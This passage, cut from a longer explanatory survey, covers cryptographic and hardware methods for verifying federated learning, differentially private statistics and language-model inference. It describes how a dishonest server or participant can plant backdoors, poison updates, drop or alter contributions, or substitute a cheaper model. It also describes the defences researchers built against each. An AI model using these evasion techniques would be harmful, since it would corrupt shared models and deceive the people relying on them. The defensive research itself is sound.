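- the proof that training on the committed records gives a model with this fingerprint.

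The regulator derives the checking key from the program and the public parameters, which anyone can do. It then checks the signatures and dates on the commitments, runs the verification and compares the fingerprint with the model that the hospitals actually use. It doesn't have to trust a chip maker or any of the hospitals to know that the computation was correct. As with a TEE, somebody still has to read the program to check that it does what the hospitals agreed.

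Without the earlier commitments, the proof would show only that the model came from some set of records. Similarly, a proof that three hidden numbers add up to 39 doesn't show whether they are 12, 7 and 20 or 13, 13 and 13. Commitments made after training would not help much, because the hospitals could try many selections of records and commit to the one that gave the best-looking model.

Commitments also make it possible to investigate later. Ozdemir and Boneh suggest Merkle commitments, in which a hospital combines the hashes of all its records in a tree and publishes only the hash at the top. In a dispute, an investigator can require the hospital to open its commitment, and could penalise a refusal. Patients can check that the hospital included their records correctly without seeing anyone else's. With a million records, each check takes about 20 hashes.

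These checks discourage false records but cannot rule them out. Patients can notice if a hospital left them out or changed their diagnosis, if they look. But if hospital A invents 500 patients, no real person can check those records as their own, and only an investigator who compares the opened records with other evidence is likely to find out.

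## What can participants in federated learning check about the combined model?

Proving an entire training run cryptographically takes far more computation than the training itself. In federated learning, the hospitals train as usual on their own computers and the server only adds up the results, so participants can start by checking the sum. This takes little computation, and researchers have designed many schemes for it. Checking how each hospital trained is much harder, and the most practical design so far relies on trusted hardware.

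### One round of training with hidden updates

A model is a long list of numbers called parameters. Suppose one parameter is 100. The server sends the model to hospitals A, B and C, and each trains it on its own records. A's training raises the parameter by 3, B's by 5 and C's by 10. The server adds up these updates, divides the total of 18 by three and raises the parameter to 106. It does the same for every other parameter, sends out the new model and starts the next round.

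Secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the server with random masks that cancel out when the updates are summed. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts.

| Hospital | Update | Mask shared by A and B | Mask shared by A and C | Mask shared by B and C | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +7 | +4 | | 14 |
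| B | 5 | −7 | | +5 | 3 |
| C | 10 | | −4 | −5 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

The server receives only 14, 3 and 1, which add up to the true total. As in secret sharing, real systems calculate modulo a large number. Each pair of hospitals also needs a separate mask for every parameter, and generates these masks from one short shared secret.

If C's connection fails before it sends its number, the masks that A and B share with C do not cancel, and the server gets 14 + 3 = 17 instead of 8. In practical protocols, the hospitals therefore give one another shares of their mask secrets beforehand, so that A and B can help the server remove the extra 9.

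### What a dishonest server can do

Suppose participants A, B and C have updates that add up to 18, but the server announces a total of 20. A knows only its own update, which was 3, so 20 is as plausible to A as 18. B and C cannot tell either. The three could detect the false total by showing one another their updates, but the protocol exists to keep those hidden.

Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators*, point out that most research on attacks in federated learning concerns dishonest participants, although the server has more power. A dishonest server can:

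- alter the total, for example to bias the model or plant a backdoor
- leave participants out, for example by announcing 8 and claiming that C's connection failed
- send different models to different participants in the same round.

A server can defeat secure aggregation by sending different models to different participants. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* that the server can then recover one participant's update from the total, however many others take part. This works even against a perfect secure aggregation protocol, because such protocols assume that the server has no influence over the numbers the participants enter. In federated learning, the participants calculate those numbers from a model that the server sent them.

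A survey, *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), recommends checking that all participants received the same model. Three hospitals can do this by comparing fingerprints of the model before each round, but it is much harder for millions of phones whose owners don't know one another.

### Tags that combine as the updates do

*Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (Zhou, 2026) describes *VerifyNet* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2020) as the first scheme for verifying the total. VerifyNet requires the server to give every participant a proof that the total is correct. According to Zhou, verification is slow and the scheme needs a lot of communication. Later researchers have looked for faster checks that need less communication.

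A common approach is for each hospital to publish a short tag of its update, using a formula that lets anyone combine the tags into the tag of the total. For example, the tag of x could be 2ˣ modulo 101. The tags of 3, 5 and 10 are then 8, 32 and 14. Their product is 3,584, which is 49 modulo 101. This matches the tag of the true total, 18, since 2¹⁸ is also 49 modulo 101. If the server reports a total of 20, the hospitals can tell that it is false, because the tag of 20 is 95.

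With a large enough modulus, nobody can feasibly find a false total that has the right tag. For a model with many parameters, the formula uses a different base for each parameter and multiplies the results, so the tag is still a single number. In *VeriFL* (2020), an influential scheme of this type, the amount of communication needed for verification doesn't grow with the size of the model.

If the server gives A and B different totals, at most one total can match the combined tag. If it leaves C out, the total of 8 doesn't match the three tags combined. But the server can claim that C dropped out and combine only the tags of A and B, which do match 8. So the check shows only that the total is correct for the participants on the server's list, and C has to notice that it is missing from the list.

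The hospitals must also calculate the new model from the total themselves. In the original design of federated learning, the server does this to save the participants work. Pasquini and colleagues note that verifying the total is then meaningless, because the server could report the correct total and still send out a model that wasn't calculated from it.

### Why the tags need blinding

The tags in this example can reveal the updates that the masks are meant to hide. The same update always has the same tag (the tag of 3 is always 8), so if the server knows that A's update is a whole number from 0 to 20, it can calculate all 21 possible tags and find the update that matches the tag A published.

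VeriFL had this flaw. In *Fixing Issues and Achieving Maliciously Secure Verifiable Aggregation in "VeriFL"*, Xiaojie Guo (2022) reports that VeriFL's designers learned of it in May 2022, about 17 months after publication. An update is hard to guess if it contains a million precise numbers, but not if it has only a few plausible values.

Guo solves this by tagging the masked numbers instead. The tags of 14, 3 and 1 are 22, 8 and 2, and their product is again 49 modulo 101. These tags reveal nothing new to the server, because it already has the masked numbers.

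In the full protocol, every hospital adds a further mask and commits to it in advance. The server publishes the total with these masks still in it, and the hospitals then open their commitments and remove the masks. This prevents a dishonest hospital from seeing the total before choosing its update. The hospitals check the tags for a whole batch of totals in a separate step, so they may receive a false total before they detect it. Guo stresses that the protocol does not stop hospitals from submitting poisoned updates, or anyone from inferring information about the hospitals' data from a correct total.

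As with VeriFL, researchers have found flaws in other schemes after publication. Zhou reports that others have broken the security of VOSA and found problems in VerSA. A hospital choosing between such schemes has good reason to prefer one that outside cryptographers have examined for several years, even if a newer one is faster.

### Signatures that add up

Bottoni and colleagues use signatures instead of simple tags. Each hospital signs its update with its own secret key, and the server combines the three signatures into one that is valid only for the true total. The hospitals post their verification keys on a public board beforehand. If the server adds an invented update, the check fails because no key on the board matches it.

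Because the verification keys are public, a regulator who has the total and the combined signature can check the sum as well as the hospitals can. *NIPVS-FL*, a scheme from East China Normal University, also aims to be publicly verifiable. The main assumption in the design by Bottoni and colleagues is that a trusted organisation creates the public parameters at the start. The organisation can then go offline.

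The combined signature does not reveal the individual updates. But the server also receives each hospital's signature on its unmasked update, and it can use the public keys to check a guess at the update against that signature. For updates that are easy to guess, this looks like the same problem VeriFL had.

The signatures also require the hospitals to round their updates. Rounding to four decimal places made no noticeable difference to accuracy in the tests, but rounding to two reduced accuracy on CIFAR, a collection of small images, from 79% to 10%.

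### Two servers that check each other

Zhou's scheme divides the work between a computation server and a verification server, neither of which can read the updates or the finished model on its own. As in SPDZ, each tag is the hidden value multiplied by a secret key, so the tags add up to the key times the true total. Unlike in SPDZ, the participants all know the key, but the servers don't. The key contains a separate number for each parameter, and each participant adds up the products to get a single 8-byte tag.

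Participants download the masked total from the computation server and the tag from the verification server. If the servers do not collude with each other or with a participant, each has at most about a one in a billion billion chance of getting a false total accepted. Each server also supplies part of the random seed for the starting model, so neither can choose that model alone. Zhou notes that a backdoor in the starting model can persist through all of training, and that this risk has received little attention in other schemes.

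| | Bottoni and colleagues | Zhou |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the test | 1 million | 20,000 |
| Time for a participant to make its signatures or tag | 2.8 s | 8.2 ms |
| Time for a participant to check the total | 10 ms | 9.5 ms |
| Extra data that each participant sends | about 2.8 KB | 8 bytes |
| Time for the server side to combine 1,000 participants' signatures or tags | 15 ms | 80 ms |

These figures leave out the time spent masking the updates. With masking included, a participant in Zhou's scheme spends about 18 milliseconds per round, the computation server 270 and the verification server 384. Zhou reports that this is about seven times faster for participants than OPSA, a rival scheme that uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), but took OPSA's figures from the OPSA paper instead of running both schemes on the same machine.

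The tested models are small, but the time to check a total in Zhou's scheme grows in proportion to the number of parameters. At that rate, checking would take about a minute per round for a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the 2019 language model GPT-2. A hospital could easily manage this, but it might be a problem on a phone.

The scheme's assumptions are a bigger concern than its speed. Zhou suggests hiring two different cloud companies, whose contracts and conflicting interests would discourage them from colluding. But Zhou acknowledges that verification fails if either server colludes with some of the participants, because those participants can submit forged values as their own updates.

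The shared key makes this worse, because one participant who gives it to the server weakens the check for everyone else. Three hospitals might accept that risk, but with a thousand phones, a dishonest server operator might only need to register a phone of its own to get the key.

Either server can also leave out a participant by reporting that it received nothing from them. The tag still matches because the servers leave out that participant's tag too. The participants learn how many updates the total contains, but not whose.

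In SealAgg, a design by Gao and colleagues, three servers do all the checking so that participants can disconnect as soon as they have uploaded their updates. This is convenient for phones, but participants have to trust the servers instead of checking the result themselves.

### Checking the server's program before uploading

Instead of checking every total, participants can check the program that will compute it. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, describe a system that Google built for this purpose. Its central component is the ledger, a program in a TEE that holds the keys to all the uploaded data. A phone takes part as follows:

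1. It downloads the ledger's attestation, a public encryption key and an access policy. The policy lists the programs that may process the data and how often each may do so.
2. It checks that the attestation comes from genuine hardware, that it recognises the firmware, operating system and ledger program, and that the encryption key belongs to this ledger.
3. It checks that the policy is one it accepts.
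4. It encrypts its data, binds the policy to it so that nobody can substitute another, and uploads both.

The phone can then go offline. When another program needs the data, the ledger checks that program's attestation against the policy, releases the decryption key only if the policy allows it, and records the access. The phone itself therefore has to verify only the ledger.

An example policy allows one program to select some of the data and another to add it up with random noise. The noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee that the result depends little on any one person's data. Each program may read the data only once, because an analyst who could repeat the calculation with fresh noise could average the noise away.

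At first, outsiders had to inspect phones one at a time to find out which programs and policies the phones accepted. Google now signs every approved ledger program and policy and publishes the signatures in Rekor, a public log run by an independent non-profit. Phones can refuse anything that is not in the log. Anyone can monitor the log to find every program and policy that a phone might accept, compile the published source code and check that it matches. A phone could also require an independent auditor's signature, but Google's production system did not use this option as of March 2025.

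### What Google's system leaves unchecked

This gives outsiders far more information than an ordinary server does, but most of it concerns privacy. The system protects a real user's data even if every other user is fake, but uploads from fake users would still make the result less accurate. The design also allows some secret code to process each person's data before the noise is added. The privacy guarantee holds whatever that code does, but an outsider cannot verify that it does what Google intends.

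The participants' own work is also unverified. Google publishes the source code that runs on participants' phones, but few phones have a suitable TEE, so it cannot prove that a particular phone ran the code correctly.

Eichner and colleagues exclude physical attacks, processor flaws and side channels (clues such as timing and memory access patterns) from their threat model. They considered physical attacks to require great sophistication, but that view is harder to defend now that researchers have demonstrated the DDRop attack with a $159 device. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (2026) adds secure aggregation inside the TEE, so confidentiality no longer depends entirely on the hardware. Participants would still depend on the TEE to compute the total correctly, because the masks used in secure aggregation do not let them check it.

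In *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) announced the technique's use for analysing data on phones. InfoQ (2025) reported that Google planned to extend it to federated learning more broadly. The first application counted words that people type, which is much simpler than training a model. According to a Google white paper, the company took two days to find 3,600 Indonesian words that its Gboard keyboard had been missing. Later in 2025, Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* described the same checks on the key service for a study of how people use AI.

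### Signed records of every training step

To find out how the other hospitals trained, hospital A needs evidence from inside their computers. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026) proposes running every training step in protected hardware, called an exclave, that signs a record of the step. An exclave prevents anyone from changing the program or data inside but, unlike a TEE, is not designed to keep them secret.

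Exclaves give up secrecy because secrets can leak. A program in an ordinary TEE often holds a key used to authenticate its messages, and anyone who steals that key can send false updates in the program's name. An exclave contains no such key, since the key used to sign its records never leaves the chip's separate security processor.

Each record contains the fingerprints of the program, its inputs and its outputs. For example, A's training record identifies the training program, the model that A received, A's patient records and the resulting update. The server's record identifies the updates it combined and the model it produced. An auditor links the records by matching the output of each step to the input of the next, which exposes many kinds of cheating:

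- If the server alters the total, the hospitals' next training records contain a model that no recorded step produced.
- If the server sends B a different model, only B's record has the mismatch.
- If the server leaves out C, the server's record lacks C's update.
- If A skips the program that removes names, the data in its training record does not match that program's output.
- If A changes its patient records halfway through, their fingerprint changes.

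The auditor needs only the fingerprints, not the patient data, and can be a hospital, a regulator or a user of the model. Guo and colleagues tested the system with four participants and six models, the largest of which was GPT-2. The protection slowed training by less than 12%. For GPT-2, ten rounds took about 3 hours and 18 minutes instead of 2 hours and 59 minutes. Running a program that removed harmful text from the training data added another 2%.

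Auditing is cheap as well. In a simulation with 100 participants and 1,000 rounds, the auditor needed 19 seconds and 162 megabytes of records.

These are good results for a system that covers the participants' training as well as the sum. But the prototype is not a true exclave, because only AMD can make the necessary changes to its firmware. Guo and colleagues imitated the missing function with software on the main processor, where the signing key is more exposed to side-channel attacks. They expect the real design to run at a similar speed, since requesting a signature from AMD's security processor takes only about three milliseconds longer.

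Even with the new firmware, the auditor would have to trust AMD and someone's review of the programs. The design also assumes that nobody carries out advanced physical attacks on the hardware, which is a considerable assumption if each hospital houses its own machine.

ExclaveFL detects cheating but does not prevent it. If a participant withholds its records, the auditor cannot confirm the claims that depend on them. Each record shows only that a step took place at least once, so a hospital could train several times and submit the update it liked best.

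Exclaves do not hide the updates from whoever runs the server, so hospitals that want to keep their updates private would have to add secure aggregation or noise.

| Method | What it checks | Can a non-participant check it? | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined signatures (Bottoni and colleagues) | The sum | Yes, with the total, the combined signature and the public keys | An honest setup, and a correct list of participants |
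| Two servers (Zhou) | The sum and the starting model | No, because the check needs the participants' secret key | The servers do not collude with each other or with any participant |
| Confidential Federated Computations (Eichner and colleagues) | The server's programs | Yes for the published programs and policies, but not for which uploads a result includes | The TEE is secure, and the log's operator is honest |
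| ExclaveFL (Guo and colleagues) | The sum, the server's program and each participant's training | Yes, with the signed records and the programs | The hardware is secure, including in the participants' own buildings |

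## When does keeping data private make results harder to verify?

Tags and signatures can show that a server added up the hospitals' updates correctly, but one bad update can still make the total useless. Suppose honest updates to a parameter are around 5, and hospital C sends 1,000. If A sends 3 and B sends 5, the total is 1,008, and the parameter rises by the average, 336, instead of about 5. The server would notice the 1,000 and discard it if it could see each update, but secure aggregation gives it only masked numbers that add up to 1,008. Hospital A can work out that B and C sent 1,005 between them, but not which of them sent the bad update.

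Privacy also conflicts with verification when hospitals hide their records, when they add random noise to a result, and when a company keeps its program secret. Faster proofs would resolve only some of these conflicts.

### Proofs that a hidden update is small

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) trained models to recognise handwritten digits and small images, and found that one participant could plant a backdoor in a single round by sending an oversized update. Their system, RoFL, prevents this by limiting the size of updates without letting the server read them. Each participant sends a commitment to every parameter of its update and a zero-knowledge proof that the committed numbers are within the limit. The server discards any update whose proof fails. It calculates the total from the same commitments, so a participant cannot prove one update and submit another.

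The limit can apply to each parameter separately or to the sum of their squares, which measures the length of the whole update. Because the system calculates modulo a large number, a large parameter can appear to have a small square. Modulo 101, for example, the square of 23 is 529, which reduces to 24, less than the 25 for a parameter of 5. RoFL therefore also requires a proof that each parameter is small.

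The limit on update size is difficult to choose because a loose limit lets attacks through, a tight one slows honest training, and honest updates shrink as the model improves. Lycklama and colleagues had good results with a limit of 1.5 times the median update size that participants report. The median remains reasonable as long as fewer than half of the participants lie.

With a suitable limit, every attempt to plant a backdoor in a single round failed, but a participant who attacked over many rounds was harder to stop. The backdoor worked less than 10% of the time on common inputs, such as ordinary sevens that the attacker wanted the model to misread as ones, but half of the time after 75 rounds on rare inputs, such as sevens written in the European style. The attack also had some success when the participant followed the protocol exactly and only mislabelled its training examples.

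Lycklama and colleagues explain that a model has to memorise rare examples to handle them well, and that this lets it memorise false ones too. A limit strict enough to prevent this would also stop the model from learning about unusual but genuine cases, which for the hospitals could be patients with a rare form of the disease.

They consider persistent attacks unlikely in practice, because a server that picks a few participants from hundreds of thousands of phones will seldom pick the same one twice. That reasoning doesn't apply to the three hospitals, which all take part in every round. One dishonest hospital would be a third of the participants. In the digit test, even the backdoor for common inputs worked more than half of the time when about 27% of the participants in each round were dishonest, although the image test required 50%.

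The table shows how long a training round took with 48 participants and a limit on each parameter.

| Model | Parameters | Secure aggregation alone | Proofs for all parameters | Proofs for a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 19,000 | 2 s | 122 s | 20 s |
| Images, small | 62,000 | 2 s | 251 s | 38 s |
| Images, large | 273,000 | 21 s | 2,216 s (estimate) | 131 s |
| Text | 818,000 | 881 s | 5,386 s (estimate) | 1,114 s |

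In the last column, the server chooses which parameters to check after it has received all the commitments. If at least 0.5% of an update's parameters exceed the limit, the chance that the server misses this is at most one in 100 million. Checking only some of the parameters doesn't work for the sum of squares, because a single out-of-range parameter can falsify the result.

Accuracy fell by no more than about one percentage point, but participants had to send about 25 times as much data. An update with 262,000 parameters took up 51 megabytes. At that rate, a participant training the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) would upload about 24 gigabytes per round. A hospital could manage that, but a phone could not.

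### Rules about more than size

Cai, Han and Meng (2025), in *VFEFL*, use weights instead of a limit. The server trains on a small set of clean data to get a reference update, w₀. Each participant i encrypts its own update, wᵢ, and proves that it has calculated its weight correctly as

yᵢ = (wᵢ · w₀) / (wᵢ · wᵢ)

where the dot means multiplying two updates parameter by parameter and adding up the products. Negative weights count as zero. The server adds up the weighted updates and scales the result to the length of w₀.

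Suppose the model has one parameter and the reference update is 5. C's update of 1,000 gets a weight of 5,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.005, so it adds only 5 to the sum. An honest update of 3 or 10 also adds 5, and an update of −1,000 adds nothing. In a model with many parameters, an update's influence depends on how closely its direction matches the reference, and making the update longer doesn't increase that influence.

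Cai and colleagues report that their prototype withstood mislabelled training data and manipulated updates, including some designed to get around the rule. It needs no second server or trusted third party, but at least two participants must be honest, and the server must follow the protocol and have clean data. Hospitals that refuse to share records may find it hard to agree on where the clean data should come from. If that data doesn't resemble one hospital's patients, the hospital's honest updates may get a low weight. The server also learns every participant's weight, which reveals a little about that participant's update.

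*PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) lets participants choose the rules that each model update must follow. Hospitals could require that each local model's error on that hospital's own records stays below a threshold, or that a model learning to recognise a new disease does not get much worse at recognising the old ones. Each hospital proves that its update follows the rules, and the server proves that it used every recorded update exactly once. An auditor can repeat these checks later from the public messages, without seeing any patient data.

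This should take less work than proving the entire training, because the proof covers only the conditions participants chose. Such evidence may also become legally important. George and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to document their training data and protect against poisoning. For medical devices, these requirements apply from August 2028.

The proofs show only that participants followed the rules. George and colleagues acknowledge that PoCoFL admits any update that follows the rules, even one that does not improve the model. The server can also leave out an update before it enters the record, unless participants submit their updates through a public log. A hospital that invents its records can easily invent ones on which its model makes few errors.

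### Records that nobody else can see

George and colleagues suggest that each hospital register a commitment to its dataset when it joins. The commitment shows that the hospital has not changed its records since then, which prevents it from inventing convenient ones after seeing how the training is going. It does not show that the records are true, because the hospital could have invented them before joining.

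Signatures from the source of the data would be stronger evidence. A laboratory could sign every blood test result, or a scanner could sign every image, with a key that the hospital does not have. Hospital A would then prove in zero knowledge that every result in its commitment has a valid signature from an accredited laboratory, without revealing the results. A would need a laboratory's help or a stolen key to invent 500 patients.

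Even so, a signature shows only where a result came from. A laboratory can mix up two samples, and a badly calibrated scanner will sign its faulty images. Hospital A could also leave out signed results it doesn't like, unless the laboratories publish a list of commitments to everything they signed. The largest gap may be the diagnosis, the most important data for a diagnostic model, because it usually comes from the hospital's own doctors and so can't be signed by an outside laboratory.

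### Noise as an alibi

Even a correct total can reveal something about individual patients, so the hospitals may use differential privacy and add random noise to the total before publishing it. Suppose the true number of cases is 39 and they publish 43. Outsiders cannot tell whether the difference is random or somebody deliberately raised the number. If the hospitals reveal that the noise was 4, anyone can subtract it and get 39.

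Biswas and Cormode (2022), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, warn that a dishonest curator (whoever holds the data and publishes the result) can distort a result and blame the random noise added for privacy. Noisy statistics have already met with distrust in practice. In 2021, Alabama sued over the use of differential privacy in the US census, citing the inaccuracies it introduces.

Their solution is to create the noise from many coin flips that the curator knows but cannot control. For each flip, the curator chooses a secret bit, commits to it and proves that it is 0 or 1. The curator and the verifier then flip a public coin together. If the coin shows 1, the curator must reverse its secret bit. In this example, a dishonest curator chooses only ones to push the result up:

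| | Flip 1 | Flip 2 | Flip 3 | Flip 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Public coin | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| Noise | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The public coins make the noise random whatever secret bits the curator chose. The verifier doesn't know those bits, so it doesn't know the noise either. The curator publishes 39 + 2 = 41. Since four flips add 2 on average, readers subtract 2 to get their estimate. The estimate happens to be exactly right here, but usually it would be slightly off.

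The verifier can turn a commitment to a bit into a commitment to the opposite bit without opening it. It does this wherever the public coin was 1, then multiplies all the commitments, including those to the patients' data. The result is a commitment to the published number, which the curator has to open. To change the number, the curator would have to break the commitment scheme.

In a test with a million inputs, all the steps took about 19 seconds on an Apple M1 computer, excluding network delays, and adding up the inputs took 0.2 seconds of that. The time depends mainly on the number of coins. Halving the privacy parameter ε, which strengthens privacy, requires four times as many coins.

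An outsider must also trust that the public coins were random. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) describes a proposal to take them from a public beacon that publishes 512 random bits every minute and is run by NIST, the US standards agency. Combining the beacon with other sources gives random bits as long as at least one source is honest.

A curator who dislikes the noise can still quit before publishing. Biswas and Cormode do not count this as a breach, because everyone notices and ignores the output. But if the curator can blame a crash, it can restart until it gets noise it likes, so anyone relying on the result needs to know how many runs there were.

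Biswas and Cormode also prove that no such protocol can withstand both a curator and a verifier with unlimited computing power. Either the curator could cheat or the verifier could learn private information. Verifiable noise therefore has to rely on problems that are hard for real computers, as most cryptography does.

### Testing the noise instead of proving it

Biswas and Cormode designed their protocol for counting. Training a model with differential privacy requires noise for every parameter in every round, and proving every coin flip would take far longer. In *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning*, Xu, Zheng and Hua (2025) therefore use a statistical test in their system, Clover.

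Participants in Clover send only the largest changes in their updates, which greatly reduces how much data they send. They split these changes into shares for three servers, hiding both the values and which parameters they belong to. Each server generates its own noise, and the servers add all of it to the total. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks whether each server's noise has the right distribution by finding the largest gap, across all possible values, between the fraction of numbers below a value and the expected fraction.

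With 100,000 random numbers, correctly generated noise rarely produces a gap of more than half a percentage point. If a server shifts bell-shaped noise by a tenth of its standard deviation, the gap is about four percentage points, and the test detects it. A shift of a hundredth of a standard deviation would usually pass. The test alone also doesn't check which parameter each number goes to.

Xu and colleagues consider the remaining possible manipulation insignificant. This is plausible for a single round, but small shifts in the same direction could add up over many rounds. In return, the checks add little overhead. Protecting Clover against a malicious server, including the checks on the rest of the servers' work, requires about 2.7 times as much communication between servers and at most 3.7 times as much computing time.

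### Programs that a company will not publish

Attestation identifies the program that a trusted execution environment loaded, but someone has to read the code to know what the program does. Companies may want to keep that code secret because competitors could copy it, and because a filter that detects fraud or misuse is easier to evade when its rules are public.

If a company publishes its code, nobody has to rely on a particular reviewer, but volunteer reviewers can still miss serious flaws, as they did with Venice's encryption.

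The alternative is to show the code only to chosen auditors. An auditor reads and compiles it, then signs a statement that a program with the resulting measurement does what the company promises. Users' software accepts only measurements with such a signature. But everyone else has to trust the auditor, and each update needs a new review. The hospitals could each name an auditor and accept only programs that all three auditors have approved, so that no hospital has to depend on an auditor somebody else chose.

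A company can also publish only the part of the program that protects privacy, as Google does in its system for analysing data on phones. But outsiders then cannot check that the result is correct, because the result also depends on the unpublished part.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs for such audits. A bank, for example, could prove that an approved risk model produced a particular result from approved data, without revealing the model or the data. The paper mentions the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the cars' software behaved differently during tests. A proof about a result from normal operation would make such deception harder, because it would show whether the approved model was in use.

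Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs are the right tool for on-demand audits, where only some results need a proof. Such a proof covers only the property the auditor asked about, so it may not reveal other problems that someone reading the code could notice.

### How privacy can make verification cheaper

Secrecy can also help a verifier, because a provider that cannot read a customer's prompt cannot tell which parts of it are a test. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) use this in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* to detect providers that charge for one large language model but run a cheaper one.

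The user chooses three extra tokens from a public list of sequences for which the correct model's output is already known, and adds them at random positions in the prompt. Other settings prevent the extra tokens from affecting the real prompt. The provider processes everything without being able to read it, for example with multi-party computation. The user then compares the output for the extra tokens with the list. If the provider used a different model, the outputs don't match.

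The outputs here are the model's scores for every possible next token. When an honest provider ran the same model in batches of different sizes, rounding changed the scores by at most about 11 in total. Compressing the model to 8 bits changed them by at least 3,499, and one more step of training changed them by at least 471. Pal and colleagues recommend a threshold of 15 to 20, which separates honest providers from all the substitutes they tested.

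If a provider skips one token of a 100-token prompt, this version has a 97% chance of missing it, because the test tokens still come out right when the skipped token is a real one. The improved version also adds one of 100 secret noise patterns to the real tokens. A small program then tries to recognise the pattern in the output for each token. A provider that skips a token has only a 1% chance of guessing the pattern.

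The recognition program was about 99% accurate in a test on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, but the protocol requires it to be right for every token. If its errors were independent, an honest provider would fail about 72% of the time on a 128-token prompt. The errors may not be independent, but a practical version would probably have to tolerate some mismatches, which would make it easier for a provider to skip a few tokens.

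Pal and colleagues compared the improved version with zkLLM, which creates zero-knowledge proofs for language models. Both ran Llama-2-7B on the same type of graphics processor with a 128-token prompt.

| | Pal and colleagues | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Generating 1 token | 22.1 s | 369.7 s |
| Generating 100 tokens | 38 minutes | 10 hours |
| Checking 1 token | 0.17 s | 1.24 s |

The new method was about 15 times faster, and it also hides the prompt from the provider. But at 22 seconds per token, it is still extremely slow for a chatbot. Nearly all of this time goes into the private computation, so verification adds very little for users who need privacy anyway. Users who only want to verify the answer still have to wait for the private computation.

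A zero-knowledge proof works even if everyone on the provider's side is dishonest, but the method by Pal and colleagues gives only statistical evidence. With multi-party computation, that method fails if all the servers collude, because they can then read the prompt and find the test tokens. It also relies on a trusted party to create the list of correct outputs. The check mainly benefits the user, who would need signed messages to convince anyone else that the provider cheated.

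### Conflicts of principle and conflicts of cost

Researchers know how to check the size of a hidden update and prove that noise is random without revealing the update or the noise. The main obstacle is the amount of computation required, so faster proofs would make both practical for larger models.

Faster proofs will not show whether an update that follows the rules is harmful, or whether a patient really had the disease. Privacy isn't the main reason, because a server that could read every update would still struggle to tell a hospital with unusual patients from one with false records, and no calculation on the records alone can establish that they are true.

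Privacy and verification conflict in principle when people don't know in advance what they are looking for. A zero-knowledge proof can only show that a statement someone has already specified is true. A regulator reading the records may notice that 40 patients have the same blood pressure, and a programmer reading the code may find a kind of bug that nobody expected. Finding such problems requires someone to see the data or the code. The hospitals can restrict access to one auditor, but then everyone else has to trust that auditor.

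## Can cryptographic proofs verify the output of large models?

Suppose hospital A pays a company to run a large language model that summarises its doctors' notes. The regulator has tested and approved one model, and the hospital wants to know that its summaries come from that model and not a cheaper substitute. With attestation, the hospital would have to trust a chip maker and whoever houses the server, probably the company itself. With a zero-knowledge proof, it wouldn't have to trust either, but until recently producing one for a large model took far too long. In November 2026, researchers published two systems, FlashProve and Sable, that make cryptographic proofs for models with 30 billion to 400 billion parameters, though only FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge.

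### A committed model, a prompt and an answer

The company starts by publishing a commitment to the model's weights. With each answer, it then sends a proof of the statement

y = F(W, x, r)

where W stands for the committed weights, x for the prompt, r for the random numbers that help to choose each word, and y for the answer. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, points out two ways to cheat with a statement like this. A server that chooses r itself can try many values until it gets an answer it likes, so Sable derives r partly from a random number that the client sends. A server could also cut an answer short and truthfully prove every word that remains, so Sable's statement includes the rule for when the model stops.

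If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the commitment. If they are secret, A needs to know that the regulator tested a model with the same commitment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, lists this among the uses Anthropic has in mind, saying that outside evaluators could confirm that customers get the model they tested.

A valid proof shows that the approved model produced the answer, not that the answer is right. If the model misreads a dosage, the proof is still valid. The company can also still read the hospital's notes, because its server needs the prompt to compute the answer. "Zero knowledge" here means that the proof reveals nothing about the weights to the hospital. To hide its notes as well, the hospital would need another technique, such as multi-party computation, in which the servers can also produce a proof jointly.

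Companies often add their own instructions before a customer's prompt. These instructions are part of x, so Solberg requires the client to receive the model's full input. A company that wants to keep its instructions secret cannot use this kind of proof as it stands.

### Freivalds' test

Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Freivalds' test checks such a product without repeating the multiplication. Take the matrix M and the list x:

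| M | | x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |

The correct product is (17, 39), since 1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17 and 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39. Suppose the server claims (17, 40). The verifier picks random coefficients, say (1, 1), and uses them to combine the rows of M into (4, 6). Multiplying this by x gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56. Combining the claimed entries with the same coefficients gives 17 + 40 = 57. The two results differ, so the claim is false.

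A claim of (16, 40) would pass with these coefficients because its two errors cancel out. The coefficients (1, 2) would reveal the error, because they give 95 for the true product and 96 for the claim. The verifier must therefore choose the coefficients at random after the server has fixed its answer. If the arithmetic is modulo 101, a false result passes one time in 101. With a much larger modulus, it practically never passes.

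Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns each takes a trillion steps, while the test takes about 300 million. But Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Maverick* that the test saves no work when a matrix is multiplied by a single list, as in the example, because combining the rows of M takes as much work as computing the product. Language models do this kind of multiplication whenever they generate text one token at a time.

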